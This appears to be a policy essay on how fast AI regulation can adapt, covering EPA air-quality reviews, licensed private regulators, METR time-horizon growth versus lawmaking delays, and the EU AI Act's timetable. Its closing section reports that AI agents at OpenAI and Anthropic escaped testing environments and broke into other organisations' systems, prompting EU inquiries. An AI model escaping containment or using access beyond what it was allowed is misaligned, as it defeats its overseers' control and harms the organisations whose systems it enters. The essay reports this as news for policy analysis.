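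The most fully developed example was the five-year review of air quality standards that the Clean Air Act requires of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Agency scientists summarise the evidence on a pollutant, and outside specialists check the summary before policy officials consider changing the standard. Some reviews tightened a standard and others relaxed one. For airborne particles, Congress also paid for much of a ten-year research effort aimed at the coming reviews, and the research changed the rule. The EPA originally limited the total quantity of particles, but after studies linked the smaller ones most strongly to disease, it limited those under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5. Estimates that McCray and colleagues cite imply that controls on particles produced about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation.

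The EPA did not keep to the timetable, however. It began several reviews only after opponents had sued and courts had ordered it to proceed. *NAAQS* (2026), by the law firm Jenner & Block, still described the reviews as often behind schedule. *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, a study by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, examined more than 1,000 deadlines under the Clean Air Act and found that the EPA had missed 84 percent of them, by an average of 4.3 years. In 2005 GAO, the congressional audit office, found that the EPA had missed the eight-year deadline for 19 assessments of the risks remaining after emissions rules had taken effect.

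Hurrying a review can also weaken it. In 2018, the EPA announced ways to speed up its reviews while disbanding a panel of scientists that had advised on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020).

These delays would matter more for AI because the technology changes faster than air pollutants do. McCray and colleagues suggest that an interval longer than five years might be adequate for air quality, but an AI review that ran four years late might assess models that nobody used any more. The air quality programme shows that evidence can improve an important rule over several decades, but also that a statutory deadline does not guarantee a review on time. Missed deadlines are the best argument for tying rule changes to test results, provided that someone outside the agency can see the results and demand action.

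### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark doubt that governments can develop the necessary tests themselves. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark works at Anthropic, which their proposal would regulate. They first made the proposal in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), released as a preprint in December 2019. They describe two shortcomings in current regulation. Governments struggle to turn laws into technical requirements quickly enough, which Hadfield and Clark call a technical deficit. Leaving the work to industry creates a democratic deficit, because companies and engineers then make choices about values that the public never authorized them to make.

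In a regulatory market, the government sets a target outcome and licenses several private firms to achieve it. AI developers must hire one of these firms, which sets requirements for them, inspects them and may penalise them. The firms compete on cost and efficiency. The government can revoke a firm's licence if its clients miss the target, which is meant to stop firms from competing by being lenient.

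Hadfield and Clark apply this approach to biological weapons. A government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing firm. An expert group would license only firms whose methods justify "high confidence" that a model does not make it easier for terrorists to produce dangerous toxins. The group would define "high confidence" and could raise the standard as attackers' techniques improved. The testing firms would have a commercial reason to invent better tests, an incentive Hadfield and Clark think public agencies lack.

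An inspector paid by the company it inspects has a reason to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this problem and cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They answer that governments can audit the private regulators, and that competitors have a reason to expose cheating. It should also be easier to supervise five or ten regulators than a thousand companies.

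That last advantage is doubtful for frontier AI, where only a few developers build the leading models. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators. A government might then supervise as many regulators as developers, and might do better to inspect the developers directly. The proposal looks more promising for the many companies that use AI in banking, hiring or transport.

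### Who controls the updates

Any mechanism that makes rules easier to change also gives someone the power to change them. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, November 2026) draws on several recent American proposals for a plan to keep that power under democratic control. Karen Kornbluh, who writes the newsletter AI Accountability Project, wants Congress to set clear duties in a statute and make companies prove that their models meet safety standards. Technical and national security experts would write the standards by a deadline. Senator Mark Kelly's framework, which she cites, gives agencies six months to define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. Under Kornbluh's plan, an expert agency with its own funding would oversee the system, and citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce it.

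Under her plan, default rules written into the statute would also take effect automatically if the agency missed a deadline, as Congress once arranged for hazardous waste. When the EPA misses a deadline to review an air quality standard, the old standard remains, so delay helps anyone who prefers it. If missing a deadline for AI standards triggered a strict default, such as a ban on releasing models above a certain hazard level, developers would want the agency to finish on time.

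The most basic objection to such plans is that they give unelected officials and experts power over a technology that affects everyone. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that legislation is too slow for AI but acknowledges that it is often slow for good reasons, because governments should not use their grave powers hastily. Emergency powers are the hardest case. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that recommendations from California's governor would let the state order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model.

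Supporters can answer that elected lawmakers would still decide how much risk to accept, and experts would decide only how to measure it. This division is sensible but incomplete, because experts who define "high confidence" also decide, in effect, how much danger the public will live with. If lawmakers were willing to state and defend a numerical limit on acceptable risk, they could reduce this problem.

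McCray and colleagues found that agencies had reasonable grounds for disliking planned adaptation. Officials asked whether it was fair to enforce a rule that might soon change, feared a reputation for "flip-flopping" and had little money for reopening old decisions. Companies complain about uncertainty, and McCray and colleagues speculated that companies might prefer a poor rule to a changing one that upset their business plans. If-then rules answer this objection better than most other devices, because developers can see in advance which test results will trigger which duties and can hire security staff accordingly. A broad power to revise rules at any time gives developers much less to plan around.

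Companies may also capture the updating process, so that each revision suits them a little better. This is a real danger because developers know the most about the technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that most attempts to define tripwires had come from AI companies' own policies. Planned adaptation offers a partial remedy, since all five programmes that McCray and colleagues studied separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who changed the rules. After cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft in 1974, and critics accused regulators of having resisted repairs, Congress made the accident investigators fully independent of the transport department. For AI, Kornbluh describes a bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs that would have the government assign testers to developers. This would give up the competition that Hadfield and Clark value,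 but it would prevent developers from choosing a lenient tester.

Courts are a further obstacle in the United States. Kornbluh writes that the Supreme Court has allowed the president to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. A statute that only required an agency to keep AI safe would therefore be vulnerable to a hostile president and to lawsuits. She proposes writing specific duties, deadlines and defaults into the statute, which leaves less to dispute in court and gives citizens definite requirements to enforce.

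But the more detail Congress puts in a statute, the less an agency can change without going back to Congress. If the statute sets a tripwire at a 10 percent chance of success, for example, and researchers later conclude that 2 percent is too dangerous, the agency may have no power to lower the threshold. Congress could let the agency adjust the figure within stated limits, as long as it gives reasons that a court can review. Such a rule would be slower to change than one the agency controlled entirely, but more likely to survive a legal challenge.

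## How fast AI improves and how long rules take

A rule that takes four years to write will be badly out of date when it is finished only if AI has changed a great deal in the meantime. Researchers have quantified both how fast AI improves and how long rules take. The figures for law are less precise than those for AI but easier to interpret.

### Measuring AI by the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Length here means the time a task takes a skilled person, so it is really a measure of difficulty. A model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

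1. METR assembles self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a computer can score.
2. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
3. The AI model, equipped with tools, attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve showing the model's chance of success at each task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 percent.

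The curve has the form p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has a 67 percent chance on a one-hour task and a 33 percent chance on a four-hour task. It reaches 80 percent only on tasks of half an hour or less.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though models usually finish several times faster than people do. That success rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's original tests, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee could do in that time, because someone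 who already knew the project would be quicker.

### From seven months to under four

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged the set of tasks and estimated the trend again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
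|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both sets of tasks show growth speeding up, but the amount depends on the tasks chosen. The revised tasks lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the growth trend between them steeper. On the revised tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in late 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 170 to 729 minutes.

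The longest tasks are the hardest to measure. METR had recorded human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and the other times were estimates. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

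ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how reliable these figures are. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times never changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of four months, that would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about five months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the doubling time.

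The other check is whether every doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so part of the early growth in time horizons was easy to achieve.

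### Signs of acceleration elsewhere

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests, so it can compare models that did not all take the same ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January figures, notes that the index has also risen about twice as fast since early 2024 as before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up on several measures around the time developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check than programming or mathematics.

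*METR Time Horizons* forecast that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results. That share cannot keep growing so quickly once it is large. The November doubling time shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

There is some evidence that AI progress is speeding up because AI is now helping to build better AI. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Because the comparison period began in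 March 2024, this comes on top of the earlier speed-up. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other developers' models. Outsiders also cannot check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

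### What the measures leave out

A computer can score the answers to METR's original tasks, which isn't true of the work in most jobs. Its November update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI tests, none of which METR's researchers found useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that top its index.

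The sharpest criticism uses AI companies' own data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from test scores with those OpenAI and Google had observed in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. If AI's performance on real work improves as fast as its test scores do, regulators have about 20 extra months but still face the same rate of change. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the mismatch with lawmaking is smaller than METR's figures suggest, though four months is too short to establish a trend.

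### How long laws and rules take

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) traced 16 federal rules in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) and found that they took about four years on average, with a range of one to nearly fourteen years. Workplace safety standards took longer. *Workplace Safety and Health* (GAO, 2012) found that federal standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, and one took 19. The rules in these studies were mostly significant ones, and routine rules are much quicker. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Jason and Susan Webb Yackee, 2012) examined Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990 and found little support for the belief that extra procedures had nearly halted rulemaking. American rulemaking may therefore be slow for important rules without having become much slower over time.

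An agency also needs a statute to work from. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, recounts *New York Times* reporting on a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted in April 2026 to require safety testing of AI models. Five months later the bill had not advanced, and the chairman of the relevant House committee did not expect a vote on AI legislation before 2027. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its two-year term must be reintroduced in the next Congress.

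Many state legislatures meet for only part of the year, and four, including Texas's, hold regular sessions only every other year. The Texas session lasts at most 140 days. If a dangerous model appears in June of an odd-numbered year, just after the session ends, the legislature will not meet in regular session for 19 months. The governor can call a special session, but must first be persuaded that the matter is urgent.

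In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, amend it until they agree. Laws agreed at first reading took about 18 months on average in the 2014–2019 term, according to the Parliament. Major technology laws tend to take longer. The Digital Services Act took 22 months from proposal to adoption, and the AI Act about three years. The General Data Protection Regulation took more than four years, and companies then had another two before it applied.

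These laws were enacted, but most AI bills in the United States have not been. *Position: Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, analysed all AI-related bills introduced in the country from 2017 to 2025 and found that only 4.23 percent reached any terminal outcome, which normally means a definite end such as enactment, a veto or defeat in a vote. The share that became law is therefore probably lower. Most of the other bills had probably expired without a decision or were still pending.

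The paper links stalled bills to committees that never take them up, difficulty coordinating several sponsors, and legislators' lack of expertise. These are correlations, so they do not show that removing an obstacle would get more bills passed. The rate is also low outside AI, with only a few percent of all bills in recent Congresses becoming law, partly because many are duplicates or are introduced to make a point. Bills from 2025 also had little time to reach an outcome. The 4.23 percent figure is good evidence that an American AI bill will probably fail, but it does not show how long a successful one takes.

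### How much changes while lawmakers work

If a model's time horizon doubles every d months and a rule takes T months, the horizon doubles T/d times while officials prepare the rule. It therefore grows by a factor of 2^(T/d).

| Time taken by the rule | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| 18 months (average EU law agreed at first reading) | 6 | 23 | 32 |
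| 36 months (roughly the AI Act) | 35 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 48 months (average in GAO's 16 cases) | 116 | 4,096 | about 10,300 |

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which is in the exponent. Over three years, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four multiplies the growth by more than 14. A measurement error of the same size would change the result just as much.

The formula also shows how quickly officials would have to work. If they want the horizon to grow no more than fourfold before a rule takes effect, they have two doubling times to finish it, which is 14 months at the slower rate and 8 months at the faster one. An ambitious European law might be finished within 14 months, but few would be finished within 8. Senator Kelly's framework would give American agencies six months to publish standards, which fits within both limits as long as Congress has already passed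 the statute.

The formula does not give usable forecasts over longer periods. Starting from tasks that take one person a working week, 512-fold growth leads to tasks that would take about ten years. Growth of 10,300-fold leads to tasks that would take about two centuries, so METR could never record a human time for them. The formula also assumes that AI progress continues at its recent rate, while Bengio and colleagues also consider it plausible that progress will slow or accelerate dramatically before 2030.

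Lawmakers could try to write rules for the models they expect to exist when the rules take effect, but forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, did worst. AI experts were closer but still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

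Forecasts for 2025 alone were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right or fairly close on four of five tests. The largest error was on Cybench, which measures hacking ability, a skill that matters a great deal to regulators. Forecasters expected a score of 62 percent, and the best model reached 82. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a researcher at METR reported that forecasts made in mid-January 2026 already looked much too conservative the following month. Specialists can be wrong about the next few months, so a legislature cannot expect to know what models will do in three years.

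### Longer tasks and greater danger

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, mostly in software, so a 512-fold increase in three years would not make AI 512 times as dangerous. Danger also depends on who uses a model, what materials and access they have, and how good the defences are. Many institutions adopt AI slowly, which delays some harms.

Danger may also increase in steps. A model's horizon could double several times while the model remained unable to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and one more doubling might then be enough. So a twofold increase might be disastrous even if a 35-fold increase had been harmless. Regulators can use the growth figure mainly to estimate how likely models are to cross such a threshold before the rule is finished.

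The effect of a delay also depends on what the rule requires. A list of tests written for models that can do an hour's work may be useless three years later if models can then do a month's work. A duty to report serious accidents to a regulator is useful whatever models can do, so it would be just as suitable after a three-year delay, although nobody would have to report accidents in the meantime.

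### The case against "law lag"

Some legal scholars reject the idea that law lags behind technology. Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, argued that most technological change causes no legal difficulty. She sorted the difficulties that do arise into four kinds: a new activity may need its own rule, it may be unclear how an old rule applies, the old rule may cover too much or too little, or it may have lost its purpose. The speed of change does not by itself show which of these has occurred, and the remedies can differ. A court's interpretation may be enough to settle an unclear rule, but a new activity may need a statute.

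Meg Leta Jones (2018), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, objected that the view of law as lagging behind technology treats technology as an outside force that law can only react to. Law also shapes technology from the start, since liability rules, patents and public funding affect which AI systems companies build. A lack of AI statutes therefore does not mean that AI developed outside the law.

The judge Frank Easterbrook made the best-known argument for relying on general laws in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996). Many court cases concern horse sales, people kicked by horses, or the vets who treat horses. Easterbrook argued that lawyers understand these cases better through the general law of contracts and accidents than through a special "law of the horse", and that the same was true of the internet. American regulators have applied this reasoning to AI. Congress banned unfair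 or deceptive business practices in 1938, and in 2023 Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". A company that uses a chatbot to defraud its customers breaks the 1938 law, and Congress does not have to amend the law for each new model.

General laws can keep pace with AI without being amended. A duty to take reasonable care becomes more demanding as better precautions become available, because a court can ask why the developer did not use them. But courts usually apply such a duty after someone has suffered harm, which is too late for a catastrophe. To require a test before release, someone has to specify the test and what counts as passing, and both go out of date. Critics of the claim that law lags are therefore right about fraud, discrimination and most accidents, but the claim is more accurate for detailed safety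 requirements on frontier models.

Another defence of slow lawmaking is that hearings, public comments and votes in two chambers give opponents time to find mistakes and give the public a chance to object. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Critics still cite it as an example of what goes wrong when legislators vote on a long bill that few of them have read.

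Two years of delay may produce a better rule if the time is spent on testing, consultation and redrafting, but a bill gains nothing from sitting in a committee that never holds a hearing. Inactive committees are among the main obstacles that the ICML paper identifies. Congress could shorten this wait without giving up any deliberation, for instance by requiring a committee to vote on a bill within a fixed time.

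Some of the inaction is also deliberate. According to Parekh, President Trump has argued that regulation would hurt innovation and help China, and many governments are reluctant to fall behind in a race or are waiting for the United States and China to act first. Faster procedures would do little to sway a government that has considered a rule and decided against it, even if that decision is mistaken.

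## How the EU AI Act's timetable met a changing technology

The European Union's AI Act is a practical test of a fixed regulatory cycle. Legislators decided years in advance when each part would take effect and when officials would review it, without knowing what AI would be able to do by then. Several of those dates have passed, and legislators have postponed others.

### A proposal older than ChatGPT

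The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. It wanted to regulate AI systems by purpose, banning a few uses, imposing duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and leaving most others alone. A system with no particular purpose did not fit this scheme. As Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) points out, the proposal did not define general-purpose AI or anticipate large language models, which can both screen job applicants and write software.

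OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the European Commission proposed the Act, and it had 100 million users within two months. The Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act, so they could add rules for general-purpose models without starting again. They argued over the most capable models until the final weeks of talks in December 2023, while AI companies lobbied to keep such models out of the Act. Under the final text, all developers of general-purpose models have transparency duties, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk.

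The Act's most important rules on catastrophic risk exist partly because it took so long to pass. If the EU had passed it in 18 months, its average for laws agreed at first reading, it would have finished in about October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Legislators would then have needed a second law to add those rules.

### A year of duties without powers

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts take effect in stages. In June 2026 legislators approved an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which changed some of the dates:

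| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

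Developers of general-purpose models had little time to prepare for their duties. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that the Commission issued guidelines for the riskiest models two weeks before the duties began. The code of practice, which describes ways to comply, was approved one day before they began, according to HaystackID (2026), a legal technology company. Models already on sale have until August 2027 to comply.

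For the first year, however, the Commission could not enforce these duties. In May 2026 its officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic about its new Mythos model and request access to it, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Agence Europe reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that such requests would become binding in August. It also reported that 40 of the 140 staff at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, worked on AI safety.

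A one-year grace period is common in EU law and gives companies time to adapt. During that year, however, officials worried about a model needed the company's voluntary cooperation to examine it. Their power to require access began on a date that did not depend on the model's capabilities.

### Why the high-risk duties slipped

In September 2025 Virkkunen still opposed any delay to the Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*), but two months later the Commission proposed one.

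The Commission's main reason for proposing a delay was that the technical standards were late. Without them, companies would have had to guess how to show that a high-risk system was, for example, accurate and robust enough. The head of an association of independent inspection companies, quoted in Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, said that many member states had also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their enforcement authorities. Until they named them, inspectors could not get the official status they needed to assess high-risk systems.

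Consumer groups objected that the proposal mainly benefited large technology companies. Their suspicion was reasonable, since those companies' lobby group welcomed the delay and asked for more. But the standards were missing, and enforcing the duties without them would have been hard on small companies, which can least afford lawyers to interpret vague requirements.

The Commission first proposed a flexible start date. According to the trade news site PPC Land (2026), the Commission would have issued a decision once standards and other tools were ready, and the duties would have started six or twelve months later. For instance, if the Commission had announced on 1 January 2027 that the standards for hiring software were ready, a six-month countdown would have ended in July. The proposal also set backstop dates of December 2027 and August 2028, when the duties would start even if the standards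 were still missing.

In March 2026 two committees of the Parliament rejected this mechanism by 101 votes to 9, because companies would not know when the duties would begin. The Parliament and the Council agreed on fixed dates instead, hoping for more clarity and predictability, according to a Parliament spokesperson cited in Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026). They chose the Commission's two backstop dates, which gave companies certainty but removed any chance of protecting the public earlier.

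Legislators chose fixed dates over an adaptive rule. The proposed trigger was not a good example of an adaptive rule, though, because it depended on whether officials and engineers had finished their documents rather than on how dangerous AI had become. Slow work on the standards would therefore have delayed the law. Fixed dates put at least some pressure on the people writing the standards. But if the standards are late again in 2027, legislators will once more have to choose between postponing the duties and enforcing them without guidance.

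The delay will also have a lasting effect, because stand-alone high-risk systems launched during the extra 16 months will be exempt from the duties until their makers significantly change the design. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, gives this exemption to high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. Systems for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but a private employer could keep using an unchanged hiring tool indefinitely.

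### Eight months to change a date

The Omnibus passed quickly but nearly missed its deadline. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. Talks broke down in late April 2026 over AI in products that already have their own safety rules, and the Parliament did not approve it until 16 June, by 423 votes to 57. The Council followed on 29 June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, a little over eight months after the proposal and six days before the original high-risk duties would have begun.

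The amendment's speed suggests that EU legislators can act in less than half their usual time when a deadline is near and most of them want the same result. But they had much less to settle than in the original Act, and most companies were happy to have a duty postponed. A new burden on the leading AI developers would probably meet more resistance.

The legislators also used the Omnibus to ban AI tools that produce fake nude images of real people. These tools had become widespread since the Act's adoption, and the Commission's proposal did not deal with them. The Council added the ban to its negotiating position in March 2026, the Parliament accepted it, and it took effect on 2 December. Nine months is fast for legislation, but the tools had already harmed many people.

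### What officials can update, and when

The Act contains several ways of keeping itself current. The Omnibus left some of them alone and changed others.

Article 112 of the Act, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 112 Evaluation and review*, requires the Commission to check once a year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must evaluate broader questions, such as whether to add whole new areas to the high-risk list. The Omnibus did not amend this schedule. The yearly review does not cover the rules for general-purpose models, which have changed most since 2021. The Commission only reports its findings, and many changes it might recommend would need new legislation.

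The Commission can itself change certain details of the AI Act through delegated acts, including some of the high-risk uses and the threshold for systemic risk. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Once drafting and consultation are finished, a change could therefore be in force in three to six months. The Parliament or the Council can also withdraw the Commission's power at any time. The original powers last five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless either institution objects. The Omnibus kept these powers and added two more.

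The code of practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last for developers of models with systemic risk. Developers can sign it voluntarily and use it to show how they meet their duties. Those that sign the safety chapter must reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think them inadequate, which makes the code more responsive than the Act's own calendar.

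The original Act would have let the Commission approve the code through a formal legal act. The Omnibus removed that option, which legislators justified by saying that codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission now assesses whether the code is adequate, publishes the result and monitors how well the code works. This change makes the code easier to revise. But the code, the most adaptable part of the system, is also among the weakest in law, because following it does not create a legal presumption that a company complies.

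### Why training-compute thresholds age

Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has the "high-impact capabilities" that make it a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations. The article also requires the Commission to amend this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. The Omnibus did not change the article.

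The threshold was attractive in 2023 because a developer can calculate the number of operations before training ends, when the finished model cannot yet be tested. More computation also usually meant a more capable model, but that relationship has since weakened in several ways.

As Dickinson and Frazier warned, more models pass a fixed threshold when developers use more computation, including some that are well behind the best. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Strict duties then apply to models that pose no unusual danger, and officials have less attention to give each one.

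Better training methods cause the opposite error. If a new method halves the 1.5 × 10^25 operations once needed to reach some level of ability, a model with the same ability needs only 7.5 × 10^24 and falls below the threshold.

Third, models now gain ability after their main training. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that developers increasingly improve models this way, partly by letting them use more computation to work through intermediate steps before answering. The largest gains have been in mathematics, software and science. The threshold does not count this extra computation because it is not part of training.

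A rough calculation shows how large the omission can be. Training takes about six operations for each of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, for every token, or piece of a word, in the training text. Producing an answer takes about two operations per parameter for every token that the model generates. Take a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens:

- training: 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations
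- a short answer of 500 tokens: 2 × 10^11 × 500 = 10^14 operations
- a long answer of 50,000 tokens, most of them reasoning: 2 × 10^11 × 50,000 = 10^16 operations

The long answer uses 100 times as much computation as the short one and may solve a much harder problem. The training total is the same for both, and at 60 percent of the threshold it does not trigger the presumption. A customer could change the model's ability by paying for more reasoning, long after the developer had calculated the training total. Further training to improve the model's reasoning counts toward the total but might add relatively little.

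Officials cannot fix all this by changing the threshold. Raising it to 10^26 operations would exempt older, weaker models from the extra duties, but also an efficient new model trained with 9 × 10^25. Lowering it would cover more of the efficient models, along with many harmless ones.

The Act's threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which limits the damage when it misclassifies a model. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. To use this flexibility well, officials need other ways of recognising a dangerous model. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from early 2026 that put a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk.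 The criteria seem to deserve the higher priority, because better ones would also help with models that no threshold can classify correctly.

By April 2026, experts and several EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The Commission already had the legal power to make the change and could have used it within months, so slow legislation did not cause the delay. Giving officials the power to update a rule is of little use if they do not use it.

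### Whether the Act covers tests that go wrong

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They allow the AI Office to demand access to models and restrict their sale, according to *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026). Earlier that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had got out of testing environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

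Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed in October that the Commission was looking into both companies. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient and had sent formal requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, writes that the Commission, in its first requests to leading developers, asked about security, including whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape.

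On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

It is unclear whether the Act's rules apply to an agent that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. The European Commission's guide to the Act, *Scope and objectives*, describes the exemption in similar terms. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), thinks this exemption settles the matter. He says nobody drafting the Act imagined agents escaping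 from a test, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say an escaped agent has entered service.

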